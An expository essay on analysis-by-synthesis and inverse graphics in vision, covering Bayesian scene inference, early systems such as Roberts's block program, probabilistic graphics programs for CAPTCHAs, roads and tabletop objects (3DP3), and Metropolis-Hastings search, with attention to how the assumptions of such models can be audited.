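# Analysis-by-Synthesis and Inverse Graphics: Can Perception Be Checked by Rendering Its Hypotheses?

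## Perception as running image formation backwards

Analysis-by-synthesis is an approach to perception in which a person or machine chooses a description of the world by working out what it would look like and comparing the result with what the eye or camera recorded. Inverse graphics is the version that takes its model of image formation from computer graphics. A graphics program computes a picture from a list of objects, their positions, the lights and a camera, and inverse graphics tries to recover that list from the picture. Researchers have worked on analysis-by-synthesis since around 1960, at first for speech and soon for vision. Another approach developed alongside it, in which a neural network learns from examples to go directly from image to answer, has done far better commercially.

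Given a photograph of a mug on a desk, a typical network outputs the word "mug", perhaps with a score such as 0.97. It is a discriminative model, which means that training has fitted a function from images to answers without modelling how a mug, a desk and a lamp produce a photograph. An inverse graphics system instead outputs a description of the scene, such as a mug ten centimetres tall with a certain profile, its handle turned to the left, standing at a certain spot and seen from a certain height. Six numbers fix the mug's pose, three for position and three for orientation. Anyone with the graphics program can render this description and compare the result with the photograph. If the handle points left in the rendering and right in the photograph, the description is wrong, and we can see this without knowing the true answer beforehand. The word "mug" can't be checked this way because it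 doesn't predict any particular pixels.

The contrast is less absolute than it seems, because a discriminative model can also output a pose, and anyone who supplies a shape and a renderer can render that pose like any other.

### Bayes' rule for scenes

Some vocabulary from probability theory makes this exact. A scene hypothesis S is a complete candidate description of what is present, including where it is and where the camera stands. A renderer turns S into the image that S would produce. No real photograph matches a rendering exactly, since sensors are noisy and graphics programs simplify, so the model also needs a rule for how far the recorded image I may stray from the rendered one. Renderer and rule together give the likelihood P(I | S), the probability of the recorded image if S were true. The prior P(S) is the probability of the scene before anyone looks at the data. A model that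 specifies both is a generative model. What a perceiver wants is the posterior P(S | I), the probability of the scene given the image, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(S | I) = P(I | S) × P(S) / P(I)

The denominator P(I) is the same for every hypothesis about a given image, so comparing two scenes requires only the product of likelihood and prior. Kulkarni, Mansinghka and colleagues (2014), in *Inverse Graphics with Probabilistic CAD Models*, built a system of this form. A random procedure generates a three-dimensional shape, the graphics package Blender renders it, and the likelihood compares outlines in the rendering with outlines in the photograph. They describe the link between scenes and images as many-to-many.

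One half of that link does most of the damage. Many different scenes produce the same image, which vision scientists call the inverse problem in optics, and size against distance is enough to show it. In a pinhole camera with focal length f, an object of height H at distance Z casts an image of height

h = f × H / Z

The sensor records only the ratio of H to Z. A 10-centimetre mug half a metre away, a 20-centimetre mug at one metre and a three-metre fibreglass mug at fifteen metres all give the same h. If the surroundings grow in proportion, the outlines of the whole picture are also identical, so they can't be used to tell the three mugs apart.

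Bayes' rule shows what happens next. Dividing the rule for one scene by the rule for another cancels P(I) and leaves

P(S₁ | I) / P(S₂ | I) = [P(I | S₁) / P(I | S₂)] × [P(S₁) / P(S₂)]

For two of the mugs, the first bracket equals one. If the prior makes an ordinary mug at half a metre a thousand times as probable as a double-size mug at one metre, the system will report the ordinary mug at odds of a thousand to one, and none of that confidence will come from the photograph. The answer may well be right, since giant mugs are rare, but anyone checking it has to examine the prior.

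Priors also resolve less obvious ambiguities. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (Yuille and Kersten, 2026) gives the example of a circular outline, which several solid objects could produce. People see a sphere, partly because spheres are common and partly because a sphere looks much the same from any viewpoint, whereas the other objects would have to be seen from an unusual one. *Vision as Bayesian inference* (Yuille and Kersten, 2006) uses a toy world of printed letters. If the vocabulary contains only whole letters, images are nearly unambiguous. If it also contains bars and fragments of letters, one image can arise in two ways. When a black bar is visible, a letter B behind it is more probable than a set of fragments that happen to line up with the bar. Without the black bar, loose fragments are more probable than a B behind an invisible white bar. Each addition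 to the vocabulary lets the model account for more images but also gives each image more possible explanations.

A system usually reports a single scene, so it still has to choose one from the posterior. The obvious candidate is the most probable scene. In Bayes decision theory, the framework that Yuille and Kersten use in 2026, choosing it amounts to using a loss function that penalizes all errors equally. This is strange for a continuous quantity such as distance, because an error of a millimetre is then penalized as much as an error of a metre. A different loss function can select a different scene from the same posterior.

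Discriminative models fit into the same framework. The term once covered only decision rules with outputs such as "face" or "not face". By 2006, as Yuille and Kersten explained, it had widened to any method that approximates the posterior directly. A discriminative model may therefore output probabilities, but it has no separate prior and likelihood that someone could inspect. Whether that matters depends on the purpose. A network that has learned the posterior well can decide well without a separate prior and likelihood, because the best decision depends only on the posterior.

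### From Helmholtz to image parsing

The idea that perception involves inference is much older than computers. In his 1878 lecture *The Facts of Perception*, the German physicist and physiologist Helmholtz described what he had earlier called unconscious inferences. He had dropped the phrase to avoid confusion with an idea of Schopenhauer's that he thought obscure. In these inferences, a rule learned from past experience remains after the individual experiences are forgotten, and we apply it to a new sense impression. Gigerenzer (2012) calls them "smart bets" in *Unconscious Inferences*. Helmholtz held that sensations are signs of their causes and need not resemble them. He also knew that one sensation can have several causes, since quite different mixtures of coloured light produce the same white.

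Two of his remarks resemble the later engineering. He regarded every movement that changes how objects look as an experiment that tests whether we have understood how they are arranged in space. He also argued that people can conceive of non-Euclidean spaces. To conceive of something we have never seen, he held, we must be able to work out the whole series of impressions it would produce from every position, and those impressions must allow only one interpretation.

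The name "analysis-by-synthesis" came from speech research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Bell, Fujisaki and colleagues (1961), in *Reduction of Speech Spectra by Analysis-by-Synthesis Techniques*, wanted to reduce a speech wave to the resonances of the vocal tract and the character of the sound source. Their analyser synthesised spectra and compared them with that of the recorded speech. Stevens and Halle ran the method on the TX-0, an early computer, to measure the resonances that distinguish vowels. Halle and Stevens (1962), in *Speech recognition*, then proposed a recogniser that would generate patterns internally until it reached a best match with the signal, and would output a string of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. The best match can still be a poor one, since even the sound of a slammed door has a best match among the phonemes.

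The first well-known vision program of this kind addressed that problem by rejecting shapes that fit the image poorly. Roberts (1963) presented the program, which interpreted photographs of blocks, in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*. *Model-driven interpretation in intelligent vision systems* (Mackworth, 1976) describes how it worked. One part reduced a photograph to a line drawing. The other interpreted the drawing using three stored shapes (a cube, a rectangular wedge and a hexagonal prism), which it could stretch, rotate, move and join face to face. Because it could not draw every arrangement of blocks from every viewpoint, the program chose a candidate shape by how a block's visible faces and corners connect, a pattern that stays the same over a wide range of viewpoints. It then paired corners of the shape with corners in the drawing and calculated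 the transformation between them. Four pairs are enough to do this. With more than four, a least-squares fit leaves a residual error, and if the error was too large, the program discarded the shape and kept searching. Otherwise, it deleted the lines that the shape accounted for and repeated the process on the rest.

Although the camera's parameters were known, the fit in Roberts's program determined everything about a block except its distance, for the same reason as with the mugs. To determine the distance, the program assumed that the block's most downward-facing surface lay on the ground. If the block were hanging from a thread, the program would return the wrong distance and size, with a residual as small as before.

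Falk's INTERPRET, a 1972 system that Mackworth also describes, avoided the problem of size by allowing only nine blocks of fixed dimensions. Its last step was to predict the complete line drawing and check it against the input. Up to three of a body's predicted lines could be missing from the input, because the system was designed for drawings that had lost a few. But a single input line missing from the prediction was enough to reject the interpretation.

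In his Stanford thesis, *Geometric Modeling for Computer Vision*, Baumgart (1974) called his design "an inverse computer graphics approach to computer vision". His programs computed a horse-shaped solid from views of a plastic horse on a turntable. They could also predict the television image of two machine parts from a model of them. Baumgart planned to compare the predicted image with the real one and then correct the estimated positions of the parts and the camera. He described this as metric rather than linguistic vision, with no attempt to name anything in English, and called his results modest. He said he would not try to model glass, fog, hair, Jello, liquids or cloth.

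By 2006 researchers were applying the approach to photographs of streets and people. Yuille and Kersten described a system that parses an image into faces, text and background regions. Fast discriminative detectors make proposals, and generative models then accept or reject them by comparison with the image. In one example, a detector finds a face in the bark of a tree. The tree model explains that patch of the image better than the face model does, so the system rejects the face. The system may also accept a proposal without checking it if the low-level evidence is strong enough. This saves time, but the resulting answer is no more verified than a classifier's label.

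After that, progress on real photographs of three-dimensional objects was slow. Kulkarni and colleagues blamed the lack of a general-purpose graphics engine and the amount of computation that inversion required. From 2013 on, researchers partly addressed these problems by writing the model as a short graphics program that makes random choices. Yin, Ge and colleagues (2026) still pursue inverse graphics in *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning*, and trace the goal to Roberts's thesis. Their system has a vision-language model write code for a scene, render it, inspect the mismatch and revise the code.

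### Human vision and machine vision

Much of this literature makes two claims, one about how people see and one about how to build machines that see. The evidence for each is different.

In people, the best everyday evidence comes from illusions. In some photographs, a dark patch happens to lie below a person or a rug where a shadow would fall if the person or rug were floating, and viewers see them float. Yuille and Kersten find this hard to explain unless people are trying to estimate the three-dimensional world behind the image. That seems fair, but it does not show that the brain makes its estimate by drawing a candidate image and comparing it with the input. Brain imaging is suggestive at most. In one study that Yuille and Kersten cited in 2006, activity in a higher visual area rose as viewers organised fragments into a whole object, while activity in the primary visual cortex fell,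 as one would expect if a hypothesis about the object had accounted for the incoming signal. They also cited evidence that people make some category judgements too quickly for any loop of drawing and checking, and they considered the details of such models impractical to test at the time. They added that Bayesian inference does not strictly require analysis-by-synthesis.

The engineering claim needs none of this. A machine that checks its answers by rendering them will work or fail whatever the cortex does.

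Twenty years later, Yuille and Kersten have become less enthusiastic about both claims. They now write that inverse graphics is "often unnecessary" for machines and for biological vision. Hitting a baseball or driving a car takes only the information relevant to the task, and people seem to reconstruct scenes approximately and as needed. They suggest that training sets for some visual tasks may now be so large that networks work on almost all real-world images, which would remove the need to specify a prior or a likelihood. They still see a case for Bayesian methods when data are scarce, and point to a Bayesian edge detector that was trained on images of house interiors and also worked well on pictures of the countryside. They also conjecture that Bayesian methods, though technically harder, will be necessary for responsible AI, by which they mean systems with understandable failure modes,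 performance guarantees and some means of control.

If networks are accurate enough without a renderer, the remaining argument for rendering is that it lets somebody check the result, and that argument needs to be tested separately. An auditor would ask four questions about a scene hypothesis and a good-looking reconstruction, and Roberts's program is simple enough to try them on.

- **What was assumed?** Three block shapes, a known camera, and contact with the ground.
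- **Was the search adequate?** The program tried shapes in an order that the drawing's pattern of faces suggested and kept the first acceptable one, so a better candidate further down the list would have gone untried.
- **Does the answer fit?** The residual error measures this, but only against the line drawing. Whatever the first stage lost from the photograph is beyond its reach.
- **Could another answer fit as well?** For distance, certainly. A whole family of larger and smaller blocks would leave the same residual, and ruling out such families in general takes formal conditions on the model and the data.

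## The model written as a program

Of the four questions put to Roberts's program, the one about assumptions should be the easiest to answer, provided someone has written the assumptions down where others can find them. A probabilistic program records them in ordinary code that makes random choices. When the code runs forwards, it makes up a scene and draws it. General-purpose inference software can also run it backwards, searching for random choices that would have produced a given picture. The ranges and odds of the choices form the prior, and the line that compares the drawing with the picture supplies the likelihood, so anyone who can read the code can see what the model assumes.

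Some recent systems, such as the vision-language agent of Yin and colleagues, instead write a program for one particular scene. *Thinking in Blender* (2026) describes another such system and reports that vision-language models remain much better at semantics than at precise geometry. A program for one scene is a hypothesis about that scene. It doesn't assign probabilities to other scenes or specify how large a mismatch to tolerate.

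### A program that reads distorted letters

A good early example of the full kind comes from Mansinghka, Kulkarni and colleagues (2013), in *Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs*. They built each of their models from four parts. A scene generator makes random choices about what is present and where. A renderer, based on existing graphics software, draws the result, and a likelihood scores the drawing against the recorded image. The fourth part is a set of control variables for how sharply the renderer draws and how strict the comparison is. The programmer gives only a prior for these, and the system infers their values along with the scene. If f(S, X) is the image that the renderer draws from scene S under control settings X, the posterior is

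P(S | I) ∝ P(S) × ∫ P(X) × P(I | f(S, X), X) dX

The integral averages over the control settings, so a scene scores well if it matches the image under settings with reasonably high prior probability.

Their first program reads CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of letters and digits that websites use to keep out bots. Put into plain notation, it looks like this:

```
for each of 10 slots:
    present        = coin flip
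    x, y           = whole numbers, 0 to 200
    width, height  = whole numbers, 0 to 100
    rotation       = any angle, -20 to 20
    character      = one of 36
    letter_blur    = 7 * Beta(1, 2)
drawing_blur = 7 * Beta(1, 2)
input_blur   = 7 * Beta(1, 2)
tolerance    = Gamma(1, 1)

input   = the CAPTCHA, softened by input_blur
drawing = all present characters, softened by
          letter_blur and drawing_blur
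require: input matches drawing, within tolerance
```

The program's first line sets a maximum of ten characters. Each of the ten slots then has a 50% chance of holding a character, so random images have five characters on average, and about one in a thousand is blank. The program could never return the right answer for a CAPTCHA of eleven characters, however long it ran.

The program then draws each character's position, size and rotation uniformly from a range, independently of the others. (The original code also makes each choice once per slot and stores it, so the third letter stays where it is whenever another line refers to it.) People also know that characters usually stand in a row, at similar sizes, without covering one another, but the program includes none of this.

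The character is equally likely to be any of 26 letters and ten digits. That suits CAPTCHAs made of arbitrary strings, though it would discard a lot of useful information if the text were ordinary English. The range in the code runs from 0 to 35, which covers all 36 characters only if the language includes both ends of a range. If it excludes the upper end, one character can never appear in a hypothesis. A reader would have to look up the language's convention to know which is the case.

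The program then samples the blurs. Beta(1, 2) produces numbers between zero and one and favours small ones, so multiplying by seven gives a blur that averages a little over two. The blur mainly helps the search. A sharp letter drawn a few pixels out of place may match almost nothing, but a blurred one matches partly, so the search can move it towards the right spot. Mansinghka and colleagues found that the search got stuck on wrong readings with a purely sharp renderer.

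The line for `input_blur` is odder because it blurs the CAPTCHA itself before the comparison. Bayes' rule takes the data as given, but here the program may alter them. If both the CAPTCHA and the drawing are blurry enough, many different strings will fit about equally well. The prior discourages heavy blur, and Mansinghka and colleagues relate their scheme to approximate Bayesian computation, a family of methods that deliberately accept near matches. The practical effect may be small, but a likelihood computed on a blurrier input isn't strictly comparable with one computed on a sharper input. A reader can notice this in the code within a minute or two, though it would be very hard to detect from the answers alone.

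The last random choice, the tolerance, is the standard deviation σ of a Gaussian likelihood. Write residual for the difference between the input and the drawing at one pixel. For N pixels,

log P(I | S, X) = −N log σ − (sum of squared residuals) / (2σ²) + constant

A large σ reduces the penalty on residuals, but the first term adds a penalty for every pixel in the image. A larger σ therefore can't fully make up for a bad match. If we ignore the prior on σ, the best value for any drawing is its root-mean-square residual, so the inferred σ gives a rough measure of how bad the match is.

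The program is short partly because it leaves out the code for the image loader, the renderer and the likelihood. In the preprint, several lines fetch these from a separate server, where they exist as short Python programs. The listing that Mansinghka and colleagues published at NeurIPS drops those lines, along with the line that sets the maximum of ten characters, although a later line still uses that number. "Under 20 lines" fairly describes the scene generator, but someone auditing the model would also need the server's code. The paper's comparison with Tesseract, a standard program for reading printed text that has more than 10,000 lines of C++, should count that code too.

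Mansinghka and colleagues tested the short program on over 40 CAPTCHAs from websites such as TurboTax, E-Trade and AOL, plus some synthetic ones with heavily overlapping letters. For each image they took five samples from the approximate posterior and kept the one with the lowest pixel error. The program detected 70.6% of the characters, compared with 37.7% for Tesseract.

This test is small, and Tesseract is a weak baseline because it was not built for CAPTCHAs. Mansinghka and colleagues ran it to show how hard their images were. If errors are independent, a rate of 70.6% per character also means the program would read a five-character CAPTCHA perfectly only about 18% of the time. I find it more telling that the program was easy to change. It originally had no rotation, which AOL's CAPTCHAs required, and adding it took one line of code.

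### A program that finds the road

The second program looks for a road in a photograph taken from a car. Six numbers describe the scene: the width and height of the road, three coordinates for its position, and the size of a lane. The renderer assigns each pixel to the ground on the left, the ground on the right, the road or the lane.

The likelihood depends on how common colours are in each region, not on predictions of exact colours. Mansinghka and colleagues grouped the colours in a training photograph into 20 clusters and counted how often each cluster occurred in each region. To score a hypothesis, the program looks up how common each pixel's colour is in the region where the hypothesis puts it, adds a small amount so that no colour is impossible, normalises, and multiplies the results over the whole image. If a hypothesis labels a patch of grass as road, every pixel in the patch lowers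 its score.

On 80 frames, every fifth one from a road dataset in KITTI, a collection of driving images, the program classified pixels as lane or non-lane with 74.60% accuracy. A hand-engineered lane detector from 2008 scored 68.31%. The program used ten colour tables, made from ten random training photographs, and chose the classification by maximum likelihood. With only the single best table, its accuracy was 64.56%, worse than the older detector's. However, the older detector needed the camera's parameters and a rough segmentation of each test image, and the program had neither. I wouldn't read much into a six-point difference on 80 frames from one dataset.

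One of the frames contained an intersection. The program can describe only a single road with two lanes, so no setting of its variables could have produced that image. Such a model is called misspecified. The 30 posterior samples that Mansinghka and colleagues drew for this frame put the lanes in several quite different positions, while 30 samples for an ordinary frame mostly agreed. Accuracy was low on the intersection, so in this case the program's uncertainty was a useful warning.

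This is only one frame, though, and Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee the same result on others. The posterior divides all of its probability among roads that the program can describe. If the image showed an intersection, which the program can't describe, one of those roads might still fit the colours slightly better than the others. Multiplied over many thousands of pixels, that advantage would become enormous, and the program would give the wrong road a very high probability.

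### Picture

Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues (2015) introduced *Picture*, a programming language for this approach. They described earlier programs as limited to scenes with few variables, restricted shapes and little variation in appearance. Picture can use the graphics packages Blender and OpenGL as renderers. It can also compare a rendering with a photograph by their contours or by the internal activations of a neural network, so the rendering doesn't need to be photorealistic.

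Kulkarni and colleagues wrote three programs with it, for faces, human bodies and rotationally symmetric objects. The body program located heads, arms and feet more accurately on average than a trained two-dimensional pose detector, on a set of images that included about 50 of seated people with parts of the body hidden. It could handle the hidden parts because its prior allowed knees to bend only in natural ways. The object program had lower error than a general method for reconstructing surfaces, but Kulkarni and colleagues point out that the general method also recovers lighting and reflectance, which is a harder task.

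The face program has one line that compares pixels and another that compares network activations. An auditor can look at the pixel residuals and see that, say, the nose is too long. Comparing activations gives a more tolerant score, but the mismatches are harder to interpret.

### Objects on a table

*3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) can represent one solid object resting on another, which neither of the 2013 programs could do. It was written for depth cameras, which record distance as well as colour at each pixel. In the main tests, the system received an image along with the number and types of objects in it, and only had to find each object's pose.

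The model first represents the shape of each type of object as a grid of small cubes, or voxels, which are either filled or empty. Before the system sees any images, every voxel has a 50% chance of being filled. It then learns the shape from five synthetic depth images. These show that some voxels are filled and others are empty, but the system remains uncertain about voxels that stay hidden behind a surface. The learned shapes overlapped the true ones by 92% to 98%, measured as intersection over union.

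The program next samples a graph of which object rests on which. Each object is attached either to the room, where it may have any pose, or to another object, with one of its faces against a face of the other. Two objects allow three graphs: both attached to the room, the first on the second, or the second on the first. In general, N objects allow (N + 1)^(N−1) graphs, or 1,296 for five objects, and the prior gives each the same probability.

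For an object in contact, the program samples a sideways offset of up to 50 centimetres in each direction, a gap with a standard deviation of one centimetre, and a tilt of usually only a few degrees. Gothoskar and colleagues based these numbers on the rough dimensions of tabletop objects and did not tune them in detail.

The model has no explicit bonus for contact, but its priors can have the same effect. A free object's prior is spread over the whole scene and every orientation, while the prior for an object in contact is concentrated in a thin layer above a surface, at nearly level angles. If a clamp is lying flat on a box, the graph that puts it there gives its pose a much higher prior density. If the clamp is propped up at an angle, that graph gives its pose almost no density, and the graph that treats the clamp as free scores higher. In one of the paper's examples, the system makes this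 distinction between two clamps in the same image.

The likelihood compares two clouds of points. The observed cloud comes from the depth camera, and the rendered cloud comes from drawing the hypothesis with a standard graphics routine. The formula is

p(Y | S) = ∏ᵢ [ C / B + ((1 − C) / M) × Σⱼ 1(|yᵢ − zⱼ| ≤ r) / (4πr³/3) ]

where

- Y is the observed cloud, and yᵢ is one of its points;
- zⱼ is one of the M points in the rendered cloud;
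- r is the radius of a small ball around each rendered point, and 4πr³/3 is the ball's volume;
- 1(...) equals one if the observed point lies inside the ball and zero if it doesn't;
- B is the volume of the whole scene;
- C, between zero and one, is the probability that an observed point is an outlier.

Each observed point has probability C of being a stray, which may land anywhere in the scene. Otherwise, the model picks a rendered point at random and places the observed point somewhere inside the ball around that rendered point. Gothoskar and colleagues used balls with hard edges because they are about ten times faster to compute than a Gaussian.

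Suppose, for illustration, that C is 0.1, B is one cubic metre, r is one centimetre and M is 10,000. An observed point with ten rendered points within a centimetre then contributes a factor of about 215. A point with none contributes 0.1, about two thousand times less. That factor is the same whether the nearest rendered surface is 1.1 centimetres away or half a metre away, so the score can't distinguish a small miss from a large one. But this also protects the system from the stray readings that depth cameras produce. Under a strict Gaussian, a single stray reading could cause the system to reject a correct hypothesis.

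The product runs over observed points only, so a rendered surface with no observed points near it lowers the likelihood only indirectly, by using up rendered points that could have matched data elsewhere. The likelihood also doesn't depend on colour. Turning a cereal box back to front leaves the depth image unchanged, so both poses have the same likelihood.

### How 3DP3 did against a neural network

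The main comparison was with DenseFusion, a neural network from 2019 that estimates poses directly. Learned pose estimators have improved a great deal since then. The first test used YCB-Video, a standard robotics dataset whose test set has 2,949 real images of 21 household objects. On these images, 3DP3 started from DenseFusion's estimates and adjusted them, so the test shows what rendering and scoring can add to a network but gives little evidence about whether they could replace one.

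The second test used 2,000 synthetic images that Gothoskar and colleagues made to be difficult. There were 500 images each of a single object on a table, two stacked objects, an object partly outside the picture, and one object partly hiding another. In this test, 3DP3 found its own starting points. The table shows the share of cases in which the average error was below a threshold. It includes several of the comparisons that 3DP3 lost.

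| Test | Object | Threshold | 3DP3 | DenseFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | Bowl | 0.5 cm | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Real images | Scissors | 0.5 cm | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Real images | Coffee can | 0.5 cm | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Real images | Tuna can | 0.5 cm | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Real images | Mug | 0.5 cm | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Synthetic, partly out of view | Coffee can | 0.5 cm | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic, partly hidden | Cracker box | 0.5 cm | 0.37 | 0.59 |
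| Synthetic, partly hidden | Sugar box | 1 cm | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Synthetic, stacked | Sugar box | 2 cm | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With an error tolerance of half a centimetre on the real images, 3DP3 scored higher than the other system on 17 of the 21 objects, lower on three and the same on one. With a tolerance of two centimetres, the two systems tied on 17. Most of the benefit was therefore in precision, which matters more for a robot grasping an object than for someone who only needs to know roughly where it is.

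Most of the benefit came from the rendering and scoring. When Gothoskar and colleagues switched off the contact graph, the model still scored 0.87 on the bowl, compared with 0.93 with the graph on. For the coffee can, the contact graph lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.74.

The gap was widest on the synthetic images, partly because they were designed with viewpoints and arrangements that were new to the networks. Even there, 3DP3 lost some comparisons. In stacked scenes, it placed the sugar box within half a centimetre in 63% of cases, against 14% for DenseFusion, but it was off by more than two centimetres in 6% of cases, against 1% for DenseFusion.

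The error measure is also lenient. It averages the distances from points on the object in its estimated pose to the closest points on the object in its true pose, so a can placed upside down scores almost perfectly. 3DP3 could make this kind of mistake because its likelihood ignores colour, and the test would not count it as an error.

All this took about 20 times as long as running DenseFusion, though the ratio is approximate because DenseFusion ran on a faster graphics card. Computation time has fallen since. *Bayes3D* (Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues, 2023) reported tracking objects faster than real time on one graphics processor, and Gothoskar's 2025 thesis, *Scaling 3D Scene Perception via Probabilistic Programming*, describes a later system whose real-time tracking is competitive with leading neural methods.

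### What a reader of the source can find out

An inspector who has the code for these programs, including the parts on the server, can list many of their assumptions without running the programs.

| | Text program | Road program | 3DP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can exist | Up to ten characters from a set of 36 | One road with two lanes | Rigid objects from a library of learned shapes |
| How things are arranged | Anywhere, independently | Within fixed ranges of position and size | Free, or face to face with another object |
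| How noise enters | Gaussian, with an inferred spread | Colour frequencies, with an inferred amount of smoothing | A fixed ball radius and a fixed share of outliers |

Someone inspecting the program can also see how much a single number matters. In a supplementary experiment, Gothoskar and colleagues pointed a simulated depth camera at a cracker box and used the model to estimate the probability that the scene also contained a mug, which was not visible. The prior probability of a mug was 0.9. With the wide face of the box towards the camera, the posterior probability was 0.37. When they moved the box closer, so that it hid more of the scene, the posterior rose to 0.63.

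We can check these figures roughly by hand. Let q be the share of possible mug poses that the box would hide, and assume that a mug in plain view would certainly have shown up. Then

P(mug | no mug in view) = 0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1)

A posterior of 0.37 corresponds to a q of about 0.065, and 0.63 to about 0.19. Both are sensible values for a box seen from the front and then from nearer. If the programmer had written 0.5 instead of 0.9, the first posterior would have dropped from 0.37 to about 0.06 on the same image. A trained network might give a similar answer, but it would have no line where someone could find the 0.9 and question it.

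The main loop of the 19-line model in Bayes3D attaches every object directly to the table, so the model, unlike 3DP3, can't represent one object on top of another. Gothoskar and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and say it would be easy to relax. They also replaced 3DP3's fixed outlier share with one that the system infers for each image, anywhere from zero to one. This makes the model more adaptable and shows the user how much of the data the scene hypothesis fails to explain. An inferred share of 40%, for example, means that 40% of the points are unexplained.

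Missing assumptions are harder to spot than stated ones because no line of the program contains them. 3DP3 allows two solid objects to occupy the same space and ignores whether a pile would fall over. It also takes each object's contact faces from the smallest box that encloses it, so it treats a banana as having six flat contact faces. Running the program forwards helps reveal such gaps, since a few dozen random scenes would soon include two overlapping objects. Mansinghka and colleagues published random roads from their prior, and a Picture program produces random faces if one deletes its comparison lines.

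In some systems, the source code also contains less of the model than its length suggests. *GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that groups moving points into objects, with a core inference engine of "a few kilobytes of source code". On video, pretrained networks first estimate depth and motion from the images, and the likelihood scores those estimates. If a network gets the depth of a wall wrong, the program will fit its model to a wall in the wrong place, and reading the source code won't reveal the error.

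Above all, reading the code can't show whether its assumptions hold in the world. The CAPTCHA program has no variable for gaps in strokes or for warped letters, so a careful reader would predict trouble on TurboTax's CAPTCHAs, which have gaps, and on AOL's, which are warped. The program still read most of the characters in the collection, presumably because blur and tolerance compensated for some of the difference. Conversely, an assumption that looks harmless can cause trouble. Objects do usually rest flat on other objects, and few reviewers would object to a prior to that effect. But Gothoskar and colleagues warn that a badly chosen contact prior could make such a system less reliable when the scene contains a person in a wheelchair. Someone would have to test the system on scenes with wheelchairs to find out.

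## Finding a scene that fits, and knowing whether the search was adequate

Once the model exists as a program, something still has to find the scene that matches a given picture. Even one rigid object has a great many possible poses. Suppose we divide a one-metre cube into steps of two centimetres, 50 along each axis, and use a standard grid of 4,608 orientations, which lie about 15 degrees apart. The number of poses is then

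50 × 50 × 50 × 4,608 = 576,000,000

Trying them all takes 576 million renderings. Adding a second object squares the number, to about 3 × 10¹⁷. At a million renderings a second, the search would take about ten minutes for one object and about ten thousand years for two.

Checking a proposed scene takes far less computation than finding one. Scoring a proposed pose, or pair of poses, takes one rendering and one comparison with the photograph. The proposer can be a neural network that nobody understands, a crude rule of thumb or a language model that writes scene code, because a bad proposal will get a bad score. An auditor who wants to know how well a reported scene fits can ignore the proposer and examine the prior, the renderer and the likelihood.

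We want to find the most probable scene, or the whole range of probable scenes, but scoring one scene can't show whether the search missed other probable ones. An untrustworthy proposer can therefore leave out a better scene, even though it can't raise the score of a given one. Factoring a large number doesn't have this problem, because anyone can multiply two proposed prime factors, and if the product is right, no further search is needed.

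### Random changes, accepted or rejected

The text program, the road program and 3DP3 all search with Metropolis-Hastings, a method that physicists devised in 1953 and Hastings later generalised. It works like this:

1. Start with any scene S.
2. Draw a changed scene S′ from a proposal distribution, where q(S → S′) is the probability of proposing S′ from S.
3. Render S′ and calculate the acceptance probability α = min(1, [P(I | S′) P(S′) q(S′ → S)] / [P(I | S) P(S) q(S → S′)]).
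4. Move to S′ with probability α. Otherwise stay at S and count it again.
5. Repeat from step 2, and treat the scenes visited as samples from the posterior.

P(I) cancels here, as it did in the comparison of two mugs. To see why the rule works, suppose that scene A has three times the posterior probability of scene B, and that the search proposes each from the other equally often. The search accepts every proposed move from B to A, but only a third of those from A to B. In the long run, it spends three times as long at A as at B, which matches the ratio of their posterior probabilities. If the search proposes A more often than B, the q terms correct for it.

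In the text program, each proposal picks one random choice, such as the horizontal position of the third letter, and redraws it from the prior. The prior and proposal terms then cancel too, so α is the ratio of the two likelihoods. A change that lowers the log-likelihood by 3 is accepted about 5% of the time, and one that lowers it by 20 about twice in a billion attempts.

That second figure explains why such searches get stuck. Suppose the program has placed a large 8 where the image has two smaller letters. Removing the 8 would make the match much worse until both correct letters were in place, so the search almost never removes it. Useful proposals are also rare. The program has 83 random choices, and each horizontal position has about 200 possible values, so only about one step in 17,000 proposes the correct horizontal position for a particular letter.

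Mansinghka and colleagues based their finding about sharp renderers on five runs each of two versions of the program. One had a sharp, fixed renderer. The other also inferred the blur of each letter, the overall blur, the tolerance and the number of letters, and it did substantially better. In a typical run, a newly added letter often stayed blurred until the search had located and identified it. The researchers compare this to annealing, in which a search starts with loose requirements and gradually tightens them, except that here the program sets its own schedule. They changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from blur alone.

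Runs like these are fairly easy to catch if other runs do better, because the stuck runs' pixel errors stay higher. One can run the search several times and keep the result with the lowest error. But if every run gets stuck, that result is still wrong, and nothing in the procedure shows this.

### Proposals that use the image

Proposals from the prior ignore the photograph. Jampani, Nowozin and colleagues (2014), in *The Informed Sampler*, replaced some of them with guesses based on standard image features. Their proposal distribution is a mixture:

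T = α T_local + (1 − α) T_global

With probability α (a mixing weight, not the acceptance probability), the sampler proposes a small random change to the current scene. Otherwise, it uses the image's features to propose a jump to a different scene. To learn these jumps for their first test, Jampani and colleagues rendered 300,000 random scenes, summarised each image by the directions of its edges, and sorted the images into 5,000 clusters. Given a new image, the sampler finds the closest cluster and proposes scenes like those that produced the images in that cluster. It then accepts or rejects these proposals by the same rule as any others.

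The test scene was an empty cubical room with a light at its centre, and the task was to find the camera's pose. Because a cube looks the same after any of 24 rotations, 24 different poses produce the same image. A pose counted as visited if any sample was closer to it than to the other 23, which is a generous criterion. Over 30 test images, the informed sampler visited an average of about 21 of the 24 poses, and plain Metropolis-Hastings visited fewer.

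In this room, Jampani and colleagues knew how many answers to expect. Usually that number is unknown, and the standard check is to run several searches from different starting points and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one search hasn't finished. Even when they match, every search may have missed the same answer, as Jampani and colleagues acknowledge.

The second test used pictures of six square tiles that partly covered one another. When the sampler proposed new values for all 24 scene variables at once, it accepted fewer than 1% of its proposals, with or without image features. It worked once it changed one tile at a time, using guesses from an off-the-shelf rectangle finder. The rectangle finder gave reasonable guesses on its own but failed where one tile hid part of another. The test shows on a small scale that an unreliable source of guesses can be useful when a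 renderer is used to check them.

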